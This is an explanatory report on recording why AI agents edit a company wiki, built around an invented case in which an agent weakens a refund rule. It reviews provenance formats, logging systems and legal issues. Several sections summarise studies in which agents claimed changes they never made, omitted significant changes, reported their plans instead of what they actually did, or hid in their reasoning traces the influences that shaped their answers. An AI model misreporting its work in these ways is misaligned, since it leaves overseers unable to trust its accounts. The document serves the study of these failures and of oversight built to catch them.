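Diffs, blame and WikiWho all reconstruct edits from saved versions. The agent's software could instead record which text the agent changes as it works. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the company behind the code editor Cursor, proposes a common format for such records. Version 0.1.0 appeared in January as a draft for comment. The format is for code rather than office documents, though a team that keeps its runbooks as text files beside its code could use it.

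A record in this format identifies a file and lists the ranges of lines that came from a particular conversation with an agent. It can include a link to the conversation and the exact model. Each range can also have one of four contributor types:

- `human`, for text a person wrote directly
- `ai`, for text a model generated
- `mixed`, for AI output that a person edited, or human work that an AI edited
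- `unknown`, when nobody can determine the origin

The conversation link is probably the most useful part. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that blame can show that somebody modified a line but not whether a human, an AI or both did it. With the link, an investigator can go from the refund sentence to the conversation in which the agent rewrote it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), from an AI coding company that supports the format, argues that linking also avoids storing long conversations with the code and keeps personal information out of the records. But the link is useful only while the host keeps the conversation and gives the investigator access.

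The format is less helpful for following a sentence through several rewrites. To look up a line, a tool uses blame to find the last revision that touched it, then finds the matching record. For the refund sentence, this finds only the September record. The June record may still exist, but somebody has to repeat the search from an earlier revision to find it. Both records would presumably have the type `mixed`, which doesn't show that the £500 was Priya's and the "or more" was the agent's.

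Records can also include a *content hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the text in a range. If an agent moves a paragraph without changing it, the fingerprint still matches, so a tool can find the paragraph in its new place. Changing even one word should produce a different fingerprint, so the record would no longer match the text after the June rewrite.

Cursor deliberately leaves legal ownership, the training data behind a model's output and any judgement of quality out of its draft specification. It also lets each implementer decide where to store the records and what to do when programmers merge or rearrange their file histories. Very little information is compulsory, so a valid record can consist of only an identifier, a time, a file name and the statement that AI produced lines 1 to 50, without identifying the model or conversation. The draft's sample records also break its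 own rule for version numbers, because they use "0.1.0" where the rule allows only two numbers, as in "1.0".

Support for the format so far comes mostly from companies that make coding tools. Cognition named Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the backers. By April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks saw early signs of adoption and advised teams to assess tools that use the format. An ordinary company wiki would need an adapted version, because the format recognises only four version-control systems for code.

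### Reactant, which asks the agent to declare its changes

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a system that addresses the rewording problem more directly by requiring the agent to declare which old words became which new ones. Separate software checks the declaration against the saved text.

Reactant works on plain text files. An author writes an instruction inside the document, next to the passage it concerns, such as "@edit: shorten" between angle brackets. The author then starts a general-purpose agent such as Claude Code or Codex, which deals with the instructions one at a time. Each becomes a separate *transaction*, even when the author runs several together:

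1. Reactant's *kernel*, an ordinary program that does the record-keeping, stores the exact instruction and a snapshot of the document. If the document has changed since the last recorded version, the kernel marks that gap as *unbound*, meaning that something other than a Reactant request caused the change.
2. The agent carries out the instruction on a temporary copy.
3. The agent submits a list of its changes. It marks each piece of text as added, deleted or transformed, and gives its exact position before and after. For a transformation, it links the old wording to the new.
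4. The kernel checks that the listed text really appears at those positions. It also checks that the listed changes, together with the untouched text, reproduce the new version exactly.
5. If the list passes, the kernel stores it with both snapshots and updates the real document. If someone has changed the document in the meantime, the kernel refuses to overwrite it.

In Xiao's example, an author asks for a proofread of "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday." The agent returns "We received the report from the editor yesterday." and declares three changes:

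| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | "recieved" | "received" |
| Added | | "the" before "report" |
| Deleted | The second "the" before "editor" | |

WikiWho would treat "received" as a new word, unconnected to the misspelling. Reactant credits the new spelling to the proofreading request but keeps the link to the author's original word. It does this for each request, and the links form a chain that can survive a complete rewording. In a browser viewer, an author can click a word to see the request that introduced it, or select a passage and step back through its earlier forms.

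The before and after snapshots alone could not show whether a new word came from an old one. An agent might have corrected "recieved", or deleted it and then independently written "received". The snapshots would be the same in both cases, so only the agent's declaration distinguishes them.

Xiao calls this a "verified" transaction, meaning only that the kernel has checked that the declared changes fit the two snapshots. The kernel doesn't check whether the agent understood the request, whether the new text is correct, or whether a linked pair of phrases means the same thing. In the September rewrite, the agent could declare that "above £500" had become "of £500 or more", and the list would pass because those words are in those positions. The agent could also declare that it had deleted the June sentence and written a new one. That list would pass too, but the chain would no longer show Priya's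 part in the rule.

### Evidence from people using Reactant

Xiao used Reactant to help draft the paper about it, and reports the history of the paper's introduction. Up to the point Xiao analysed, the introduction had 62 recorded states: one starting version, 38 successful requests and 23 unbound states. Of the requests, 18 were general edits and 8 were proofreads. The rest filled placeholders, added citations or discussed the text. Twenty requests went through Codex and 18 through Claude Code, so a single history covered work by two companies' agents.

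More than a third of the recorded changes, the 23 unbound states, have no request behind them. Somebody may have typed the text, pasted it in or used another tool, and Reactant can't distinguish these cases. This is acceptable, since people will always edit by hand and an entry marked as unexplained is better than a wrong name. But even the system's inventor, writing about the system, left many gaps, and office staff with less interest in provenance would probably leave more.

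Three academic colleagues also used Reactant for over four months, and each reported at least 100 transactions across three or more projects. One of them investigated a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student who also used the system. Using the history, they traced it to an overly vague instruction that had caused the agent to change a second file as well. The same user could tell apart their own writing, text that AI had only proofread, and passages it had generated.

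Another colleague often switched between agents because of usage limits and valued having one continuous history. This colleague also compared versions several requests apart to see the combined effect of those requests. The third usually asked an agent to explain a sentence using the records, then checked the answer in the viewer. The third also had an agent search the history for repeated instructions and turn them into a writing style guide.

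These accounts show that people can use the records to answer real questions, and the vague instruction is close to what the retailer's investigator hopes to find. But the accounts are weak evidence of how well Reactant would work elsewhere. All three users were experienced researchers who knew its inventor, and Xiao collected their views mainly in informal conversations. Xiao did not formally compare Reactant with other tools and gives no figure for how often the agents linked the right words.

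Reactant also fits Tom's tidy-up badly, because it works best with specific requests placed beside specific sentences, and a person has to open a page to place one. Tom gave one instruction for forty pages, so every changed sentence would trace back to the same request to tidy. Colleagues may also be editing the live wiki while the agent works, and the kernel would then reject the agent's changes. A company could still require an agent to submit declared links, as Reactant does, whenever it saves a page.

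### Where the wording stops being a guide

With good declared links, the investigator could follow the September sentence through the June version to Priya's original and see when "duty" disappeared. That would be strong evidence that Priya didn't weaken the rule, and it would identify the run that did. The links wouldn't have alerted anyone in September, because the system would record a change of rule in the same way as a change of style. To catch the change, a person or another model has to compare what the two sentences require of a clerk. A current model would probably notice "or more" if someone asked it to look for changed rules.

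The lineage also starts only when the words reach the page. If the £500 limit came from a finance meeting, the earliest record would still show Priya typing it. Similarly, in Xiao's own history, the word "faster", in a claim about editing speed, entered the introduction when the author told an agent to relate the text to earlier findings. Reactant can show that request and the sentence that the edit replaced. But the finding came from other researchers, and a reader learns that from the citation, not from the word's history.

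Words can change meaning even when nobody edits them. Flöck makes this point about identical phrases in different parts of an article, where the surrounding text determines what they refer to. Suppose an agent moves Priya's original sentence under a new heading, "Online orders". Every word is still hers, but a shop clerk may now reasonably conclude that the limit doesn't apply at the till. Or suppose an agent edits a separate page of definitions so that "duty manager" includes shift supervisors. More people can then approve large refunds, although the refund page has no new version to trace.

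## Recording why an agent changed a page

With good records of the wording, an investigator can find the run in which "the duty manager" became "a manager", but not the agent's reason for the change. If a colleague had made the change, the investigator could ask them why. Policy Tidier will also give a fluent answer if asked, but its only information about the June run is what the software saved, so any reliable explanation has to come from those records.

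### Five records of the same edit

A page's history could store the request, the sources the agent read, the edit summary (a short note attached to the change), the session record (the log of the agent's whole run) and the raw reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). In the table, "platform" means the wiki and the software that runs the agent, but not the model.

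| Record | Who produces it | What it proves | Cost of keeping it | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The platform, by saving Tom's words | What Tom asked for | A few lines of text | Priya and the investigator |
| Sources read | The platform, from the agent's actions | Which pages the agent opened, but not which ones influenced it | Small for a list of pages and versions, larger for full copies | Anyone checking the agent's stated reason |
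| Edit summary | The agent | Only what the agent stated | One or two sentences | Everyone who opens the edit history |
| Session record | The platform, although it includes the agent's messages | What the agent did, and in what order | Long logs, often with confidential material | Administrators, investigators and lawyers |
| Raw reasoning trace | The model | What the model wrote while working | Long text that the model's provider may withhold | Researchers, and occasionally an investigator |

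The request is easy to store, but Tom's words may be only part of it. An agent like Policy Tidier also has standing instructions, and a line in them such as "prefer general terms to job titles" could explain the missing "duty" better than anything Tom typed. For a scheduled run, those instructions and the trigger are the whole request. The platform should store the version of the instructions in force on 9 June, because somebody may have edited them since.

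The list of sources needs version numbers for the same reason, and it is most useful when the platform compiles it. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant that has no control over its own record. Separate software adds a line to a log for each action the agent takes, and never changes or deletes earlier lines. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its plan is a poor substitute for a log of what it did.

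A full session log already contains the request and the sources, but they are worth storing separately because few people will have permission to open the log, and fewer will read it.

### How often the summary matches the change

Most colleagues will see only the edit summary. The best large-scale evidence on how accurate such summaries are comes from software, where coding agents submit *pull requests* for a project's maintainers to accept or reject. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes with a written description.

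Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They gave each description a score for how well it matched the code:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

- *Scope* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed.
- *File type* measures whether the agent really modified the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation.
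- *Task type* measures whether the wording suits the kind of job, such as fixing a bug.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the team then chose a cut-off of 0.61 because it best reproduced those labels. A lower score counts as a high mismatch. A description that fails completely on file type can score at most 0.6, so it always falls below the cut-off. One that fails completely on only scope or only task type can still score 0.7 and pass.

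By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) had a high mismatch. The rate varied from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. For documentation tasks, the closest match to wiki editing, the rate was 1.0% (29 of 2,815).

The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes it had never made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, as a summary of "wording only" would do for the refund edit. Another 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

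Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the high-mismatch pull requests and 80.0% of the others. For documentation, the figures were 34.5% and 89.8%. Many of the high-mismatch pull requests may have been unfinished, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers spotted bad descriptions and rejected them. Copilot produced 234 of the 406, and maintainers accepted only eight of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the set of changes isn't empty and to look out for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". The link between mismatch and rejection held after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but the study can't show that one caused the other.

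The 1.7% is a rough figure too. In the hand-labelled sample, about a quarter of the pull requests the detector flagged were false alarms (precision 0.742), and it missed 45% of the real mismatches (recall 0.548). An alternative detector, which compared the meaning of the two texts, flagged 60% of all pull requests and was nearly always wrong. The agents are also out of date, since the dataset of pull requests ends in July 2025.

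Two other studies of the same dataset are more favourable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones and found that the agents' descriptions matched the code at least as well as the humans' did. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents averaged 0.83 and humans 0.78. However, the study included only pull requests that maintainers had accepted, which leaves out most of those that Gong's team flagged.

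Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual saved steps better than humans did (0.72 against 0.68) but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). The differences are small, but they suggest asking Policy Tidier for a separate summary of each page instead of one for all forty.

### When the summary matches but the reason is wrong

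These three studies compare descriptions with changes, but they don't test whether the agent gave the right reason. Suppose Policy Tidier's summary for the refund page was "Shortened the approval sentence to match the returns policy." The length is about right, the edit is to the page it mentions, and the wording suits a tidy-up, so a detector like Gong's would pass it even if the agent had never opened the returns policy.

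*MCAIR* (2026) addresses a related failure, in which an agent reports completing a task as required when it didn't. In some of its examples, an agent can't open a required file, so it guesses an answer or uses another source without disclosing this. Under this definition, an agent may use a substitute if it makes that clear in its report. If Policy Tidier couldn't open the returns policy and guessed at its wording, an honest summary would include both facts.

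Agents' summaries may be least reliable when a run goes badly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with logs of their work and found that the reports covered about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more closely its report matched the plan, so a reader would get an account of the work the agent had intended to do.

It is unclear how common this is in ordinary use. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes that researchers found. Because the figure is a share of those episodes and not of all sessions, Priya can't use it to estimate how many summaries to distrust.

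As one remedy, Hasan and Biswas recommend tying status reports to command logs, file comparisons and checks of the final result, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). On a wiki, the platform could fill in which pages changed and which sources the agent opened, leaving the agent to write only the reason. If the summary cited the returns policy but the platform's list of sources didn't include it, the investigator would know at once that something was wrong.

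### Whether a reasoning trace reveals the cause

A reasoning trace seems a more promising place to find the reason for an edit, because the model writes it before or during the edit. It can run to thousands of words and often reads like someone thinking aloud. Researchers have tested whether traces are complete by planting a known influence and checking whether the model mentions it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer from the user. When a hint changed the model's answer, it was acknowledged in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's.

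*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint over 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied by type of hint. When a user's suggestion had swayed the answer, the traces acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. This is a concern for office work, where the main influence on an agent is often a user's request.

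Young also searched the traces and final answers for keywords. About 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the information, though part of the gap may be because answers are shorter. Whatever the cause, an edit summary resembles a final answer and could omit an influence that the trace contains, which is a reason to keep traces. The exact percentages deserve less weight, because Young has also found that three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

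Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted into the model's reasoning trace a reason to leave Einstein out, and let the model continue. Some reasons were plausible, such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

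| Model | Included the expected item normally | Included it after a plausible planted reason | Disclosed the plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The planted text changed the answers, so a trace can affect what a model does. But when the researchers asked for an explanation, the models usually cited something else, such as a preference for a range of scientific fields. The disclosure rates may be too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked even in runs where the model had included Einstein after all. Still, the experiment is a reason not to ask Policy Tidier in September why it dropped "duty" in June and treat the reply as a record.

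None of these experiments involved editing documents, and offices now use newer models. Traces are probably more informative for some jobs than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier findings that traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task. A current model can reword one sentence with hardly any reasoning, so the trace for the refund edit might be sparse or irrelevant. Planning how to reorganise forty pages would take more reasoning, so the trace of that planning could be more useful.

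### What providers make available

Most companies can't keep an agent's raw reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Recent models return no reasoning text by default, though developers can turn on a summary, which a different model writes. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, so that Anthropic's servers can use it to continue the conversation.

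OpenAI's *Reasoning models* similarly says that OpenAI does not expose its hosted models' raw reasoning and that developers get a summary only if they request one. The open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to return their raw reasoning. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could therefore store complete traces.

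For a typical office agent, the "reasoning" in a log is one model's summary of another model's text, and that text may itself omit what mattered. A company also can't rely on telling the agent to write out its reasoning in the edit summary, because Anthropic warns that some models may refuse to put their internal reasoning in an answer. It makes more sense to ask for the source that supports the change, since a reader can check it.

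### Checking the reason against sources

A trace is good evidence of what the model wrote and a useful lead on why it made an edit. If it contains "the style guide prefers general terms", the investigator knows to open the style guide next. The guide may also have influenced the edit without being mentioned in the trace.

A cited source gives the investigator firmer evidence. Suppose the agent cites section 3 of the style guide as its reason for dropping "duty". The platform's list confirms that the agent opened the guide, and the investigator can read section 3 and judge whether it supports the change. This doesn't prove that the section caused the edit. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that provenance can establish where an agent came from and how it was built, but not why it acts as it does. However, the retailer mainly needs to decide whether the new sentence is justified, and the source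 is enough for that.

If the cause matters, for example because the agent is about to tidy another four hundred pages, the retailer can run a test similar to the hint experiments. It could give the agent the same request and page versions several times, with and without the style guide, and count how often "duty" disappears. The experiment requires the original inputs and preferably the same model, which the provider may have withdrawn by then. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that stores agent runs so that people can replay and compare them, partly for investigations like this.

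### How long records last and who can open them

A policy page may stay in use for years, and nobody noticed the refund mistake until months after the edit. The records that would explain an edit are often gone by then, or the people who need them can't open them.

Notion's *Audit log* covers up to 365 days. It shows when pages were edited, and an administrator can filter it by person or agent. Only organisation owners on the Enterprise plan can open it, so a page owner like Priya would have to ask one of them. Companies can also send the events to their own security software and keep them for longer, but those copies leave out the content of the pages. They would show that Policy Tidier edited the refund page at 14:12, but would not include the wording about "duty".

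In the document editor OpenKnowledge, a panel lists every file an agent has changed in its current session, with the details of each edit and a button to undo it. According to OpenKnowledge's *Agent activity*, the panel clears shortly after the agent disconnects, while a separate timeline keeps the lasting record of who changed what. The panel works well for someone who is watching the agent, which Tom probably wasn't.

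Investigators may also need to know that nobody has altered a log since the run. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for signed session records, with separate entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. It recommends keeping the records for at least 12 months. The proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and was updated in August 2026.

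A digital signature makes later tampering detectable but doesn't guarantee that the log was accurate when it was signed. If Policy Tidier wrote its own log and left out a page it had misread, the signature would still be valid. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries, and their format includes a field that identifies the recording tool separately from the agent. For the retailer, having the platform write the log probably matters more than having it signed.

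### Confidential material and lawsuits

Session records can be more sensitive than the pages they explain. An agent tidying forty policies might read a disciplinary procedure that names an employee, or a finance note about shops the retailer plans to close. What it reads goes into the log, including any passwords left on a page. The model may also write its own conclusions about people in its reasoning. If every reader of the refund page could open the full record, some would see text from pages that the wiki normally hides from them.

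Linking to sources is safer than copying them. The history entry can identify a source by title and version, and the wiki can apply its usual permissions when a reader clicks. Even a title can reveal something confidential, so the wiki may need to show some readers only "one restricted page". For full logs, Birkholz and colleagues suggest in their draft automatically redacting common patterns and storing personal data apart from the audit details, so that a company can delete the personal data earlier. *NovaFabric* attaches a signed statement that someone has removed a secret, without revealing the secret.

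Litigation is the other complication. If the customer's £1,800 refund led to a lawsuit, the other side could ask for the agent's logs. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's guide to US practice, argues that opposing parties are likely to request an agent's memory and approval trail, since these can show what a person knew and authorised, and when. Courts already treat AI logs as potential evidence. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have to suspend routine deletion of relevant records, including agent logs due to be deleted after 12 months.

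Lawyers' advice recorded in a log may also have to be disclosed. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a judge held that legal privilege didn't protect 31 documents that a defendant had created with a consumer AI tool. The ruling depended heavily on the tool's consumer terms, and Arnold & Porter notes that courts may treat a company's own AI service differently.

A company may also have a duty to produce records it can't easily reach. In US cases, parties must produce documents in their "possession, custody, or control". If Tom ran the tidy-up from a personal AI account, the retailer would have the forty changed pages, but the instructions, drafts and approvals would be in Tom's account. Whether the retailer controls them could depend on its staff policies and on the court. The retailer can avoid most of this problem by requiring employees to run agents that edit its wiki from company accounts.

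### Full transcripts or short records

The best argument for keeping full transcripts is that nobody can predict which details will matter, and a short record has room only for those its designers thought of in advance. If Policy Tidier had opened the wrong version of the style guide because a search failed, the transcript would include that, but a form with a box for "reason" probably would not. Agents also mention only a small share of their actions in their own reports, which is another reason to keep the full transcript. Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since most of this material is text.

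However, a clerk or new page owner in a hurry won't read a transcript covering forty pages to learn why one word changed. Transcripts also cost money to redact and to search in a lawsuit, and a long one can make readers trust its explanation more than they should.

A November 2026 opinion piece in Legal Reader proposes something shorter, an "action receipt" that law firms would require whenever an agent changes a client's records. The receipt would list who authorised the action, which agent and tools were involved, what data the agent accessed, what it proposed, any approval and the final result. The systems that accept the action would generate the receipt, so it wouldn't depend only on the agent's own account. The proposal comes without test results, but it fits the evidence on agents' self-reports and would also suit a wiki.

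The retailer could keep both a short record with each version of the page, for as long as it keeps that version, and the full session record for a fixed period, with access to the session record limited to a few people. Twelve months would be a reasonable start, with longer periods for pages where mistakes tend to surface late. The short record must contain the request and the source list from the beginning, because nobody can reconstruct them once the session record is deleted. I would give the summary of the model's reasoning the lowest priority.

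### A history entry for the refund page

With invented details, an entry for Tom's tidy-up could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Version 15, 9 June, 14:12, by Policy Tidier for Tom, no approver | Recorded by the platform |
| Request | "Tidy these forty policy pages. Keep them short and consistent." | Recorded by the platform |
| Standing instructions | Policy Tidier instructions, version 7 | Recorded by the platform |
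| Sources opened | Refund approval, version 14; style guide, version 6; the other 39 pages in the batch | Recorded by the platform |
| Before | "Refunds over £500 need approval from the duty manager." | Recorded by the platform |
| After | "Refunds over £500 should have a manager's approval." | Recorded by the platform |
| Summary | "Shortened the approval sentence." | Declared by the agent |
| Reason | "The style guide prefers general terms to job titles." | Declared by the agent |
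| Supporting source | Style guide, version 6, section 3 | Declared by the agent; the platform confirms only that the agent opened the guide |
| Effect on the rule | "None" | Declared by the agent |
| Session record | Link, open to wiki administrators until 9 June next year | Recorded by the platform |
| Reasoning trace | Not available from the provider | Recorded by the platform |

The agent writes only four of the twelve fields, and the platform can fill in the rest. The wiki should show readers which fields the agent wrote, perhaps by putting them under a heading such as "Policy Tidier's explanation". If the agent leaves one of its fields blank, the platform should not fill it in. An explanation that somebody requests months later should go in a separate, dated note.

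In this example, "None" is wrong because the edit weakened the rule. The entry doesn't prevent the mistake, but it puts the claim next to the two sentences that contradict it, so Priya or another reader can see the problem in a few seconds.

The investigator can then open section 3 of the style guide. Suppose it recommends general terms "where the exact role doesn't matter". In that case, the agent misapplied real guidance, and the retailer might clarify the guide or add an exception for approval rules. But section 3 has nothing to do with the change from "need" to "should", and the agent gave no other reason. To find out why the agent made that change, the investigator would have to open the session record before it expires, or run the tidy-up again and see whether the agent makes the same change.

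## How errors build up and lose their source over repeated rewrites

So far the retailer has investigated a single edit. But Policy Tidier will probably rewrite the same forty pages again, perhaps every month, starting each time from the text its last run left. Other agents and employees will also copy from those pages. Repeated rewriting and copying can each make a wiki less accurate, even if every edit looks harmless, and the errors are hard to correct once nobody knows where a sentence came from.

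### Twenty edits in a row

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that directly tests repeated editing. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including recipes, program code and music notation, in 310 simulated work environments. A model edits a document repeatedly, without anyone checking its work between edits.

Checking so many edits by hand would be impractical, so the tasks come in reversible pairs. For example, a model might split a list of refunds into one file per shop, then merge them back into one list. If it does both correctly, the merged list has the same content as the original. Software written for each kind of document compares the two and calculates a *reconstruction score*, roughly the percentage of the content that survived. According to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*,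 the comparison focuses on changes in meaning, not formatting or style.

The researchers tested 19 models on chains of 20 edits, or ten pairs. The three best (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost 25% of the content on average. At a constant rate, that would be a loss of about 1.4% of the remaining content per edit (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75). But the documents deteriorated faster at first. GPT 5.4 lost nearly 3 points per edit over the first pair and about 0.3 points per edit over the last pair.

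| GPT 5.4's score | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| With tools for running code and handling files | 89.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| Without irrelevant files in the environment | 94.7 | 83.5 | 77.8 |
| Documents of about 1,000 tokens (750 words) | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| Documents of about 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

All four models retested with basic tools did worse than they had without them. Performance kept declining over longer chains of edits, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 edits.

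Most pairs of edits left the document almost intact, but a single pair would sometimes lower the score by ten points or more, a pattern that the averages obscure. These bad pairs caused about 80% of the total loss, and by the twentieth edit 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had included at least one. Five harmless edits are therefore only weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless. The best models also tended to corrupt content instead of deleting it, so a damaged page may look complete.

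These models are no longer the newest, and later ones probably lose less. Among OpenAI's models, the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 for the oldest model tested to 71.5 for the newest, which was released 16 months later.

### Why page upkeep is easier than the benchmark

Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and warns against treating it as a measure of production systems, which often check their own output and use tools built for specific file types. Results depended heavily on document type. Strong models lost 19–34% overall, but less than 1% on average for Python code.

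The tasks are also harder than most wiki maintenance. Models had the most trouble splitting, merging and reclassifying whole documents, and less trouble with local changes to the text. Updating a phone number on the refund page is a local change, and if the agent edits only that line, the rest of the page stays the same. The page is short, too, and short documents held up much better.

Passing text along without transforming it seems to cause little damage. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model re-encoded information six times under instructions to keep it faithful, and the researchers could still recover at least 97.3% of the answers they looked for at the end. They concluded that the collapse seen in other studies requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content.

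Tom's request to tidy forty pages falls in between, because "tidy" leaves the agent to decide how much to rewrite. Agents can change more than they need to. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) compared models' bug fixes with the smallest change that would have worked. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, repaired 82% of the programs, but its excess changes were more than four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7's. These results are for code, and the refund page has no tests to catch a bad rewrite.

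The percentage of content lost is also a poor measure of harm on a policy page. The June tidy-up kept nearly everything on the refund page, but losing the rest cost the retailer £1,800.

### Agents that rewrite their own notes

Some agents keep notes on past tasks and continually revise them, which is more like maintaining a wiki than splitting and merging files. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long series of pattern puzzles and full control over their notes. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of the test puzzles without notes. With notes it reached 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 began at 40%, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, so its notes still helped, but less than at their peak. Two other models finished at or below where they had started.

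Another of their experiments shows that rewriting notes can itself make them worse, even when the source information is correct. GPT-5.4 could solve a set of 19 puzzles every time without notes. The researchers then had it write notes from the correct solutions to those puzzles. When it wrote the notes in one pass, it still solved all 19. When it revised them after each puzzle, it could solve only about half by the tenth round.

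Zhang and colleagues traced this partly to rewriting, which can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. The refund rule lost a condition in the same way when "the duty manager" became "a manager". The next rewrite can't restore a lost condition, because the agent is working from notes that no longer mention it. Agents that could keep the original records alongside their notes, or in place of them, did about twice as well as agents that had to summarise every time.

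This evidence comes from puzzles, but the remedy applies fairly easily to office documents. Policy Tidier could work from Priya's original sentence and the finance decision behind it instead of from its own last draft. This requires the wiki to have a record of both the sentence and the decision.

An error may return even after someone corrects the notes. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a faulty lesson, records what it did, and then draws the same lesson from that record. Suppose Priya restores "the duty manager" in October. An agent that writes guidance from the refund log would find months of large refunds approved by other managers, and might reasonably conclude that any manager can approve them. Wang and colleagues got better results when they stored the records with their outcomes and wrote fresh guidance for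 each task, although they note that old mistakes can still return through the records.

### Five pages that agree

The other process begins when text is copied into other documents. Suppose an agent copies the weakened refund rule into the till guide, the returns FAQ, the induction notes for Christmas staff and the store managers' handbook. A new supervisor isn't sure that any manager can approve a large refund, so she looks it up and finds the same rule on five pages. Whether the match is good evidence that the rule is right depends on where each page's wording came from.

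The supervisor can use odds to calculate how strongly agreement between pages supports the rule. Suppose she starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that the rule is right. Each page has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the page would be to state the rule if the rule were right than if it were wrong. Suppose this ratio is 4 for a page whose writer checked independently. She multiplies her old odds by the ratio for each page to get her new odds.

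A copy has a ratio of 1, because it would repeat the original whether the original was right or wrong.

| Where the five pages came from | Calculation | Odds that the rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Five people who each checked | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 1,024 to 1, or 99.9% |
| One page and four copies of it | 1 × 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 4 to 1, or 80% |

She would be wrong about one time in a thousand in the first case and about one time in five in the second. The pages could be identical in both cases, so she can't tell which case she is in by reading them and needs to know their provenance.

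Many real pages fall between these extremes. A shop manager who copied the rule into a local guide might have noticed if it conflicted with how the shop worked, so the copy adds a little evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence agreeing reports add in one simple set-up, where each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies.

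Wikipedia's editors have dealt with circular support for years. In 2008 an American student added an invented name, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the name, and the article later cited one of them as its source, according to a 2014 account in the New Yorker. A reader who followed the footnote would then have found what looked like independent support. But Wikipedia's public edit history still showed that the name was in the article before it was in the newspaper.

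### Whether agents notice the copies

An agent answering the supervisor's question could in principle recognise that four of the five pages are copies, but the evidence on whether models do this is mixed. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they strongly discount exact repeats. But agents usually reword what they copy, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models favoured repeated, paraphrased evidence over distinct independent evidence. Rewording a copied rule therefore removes a clue that it was a copy.

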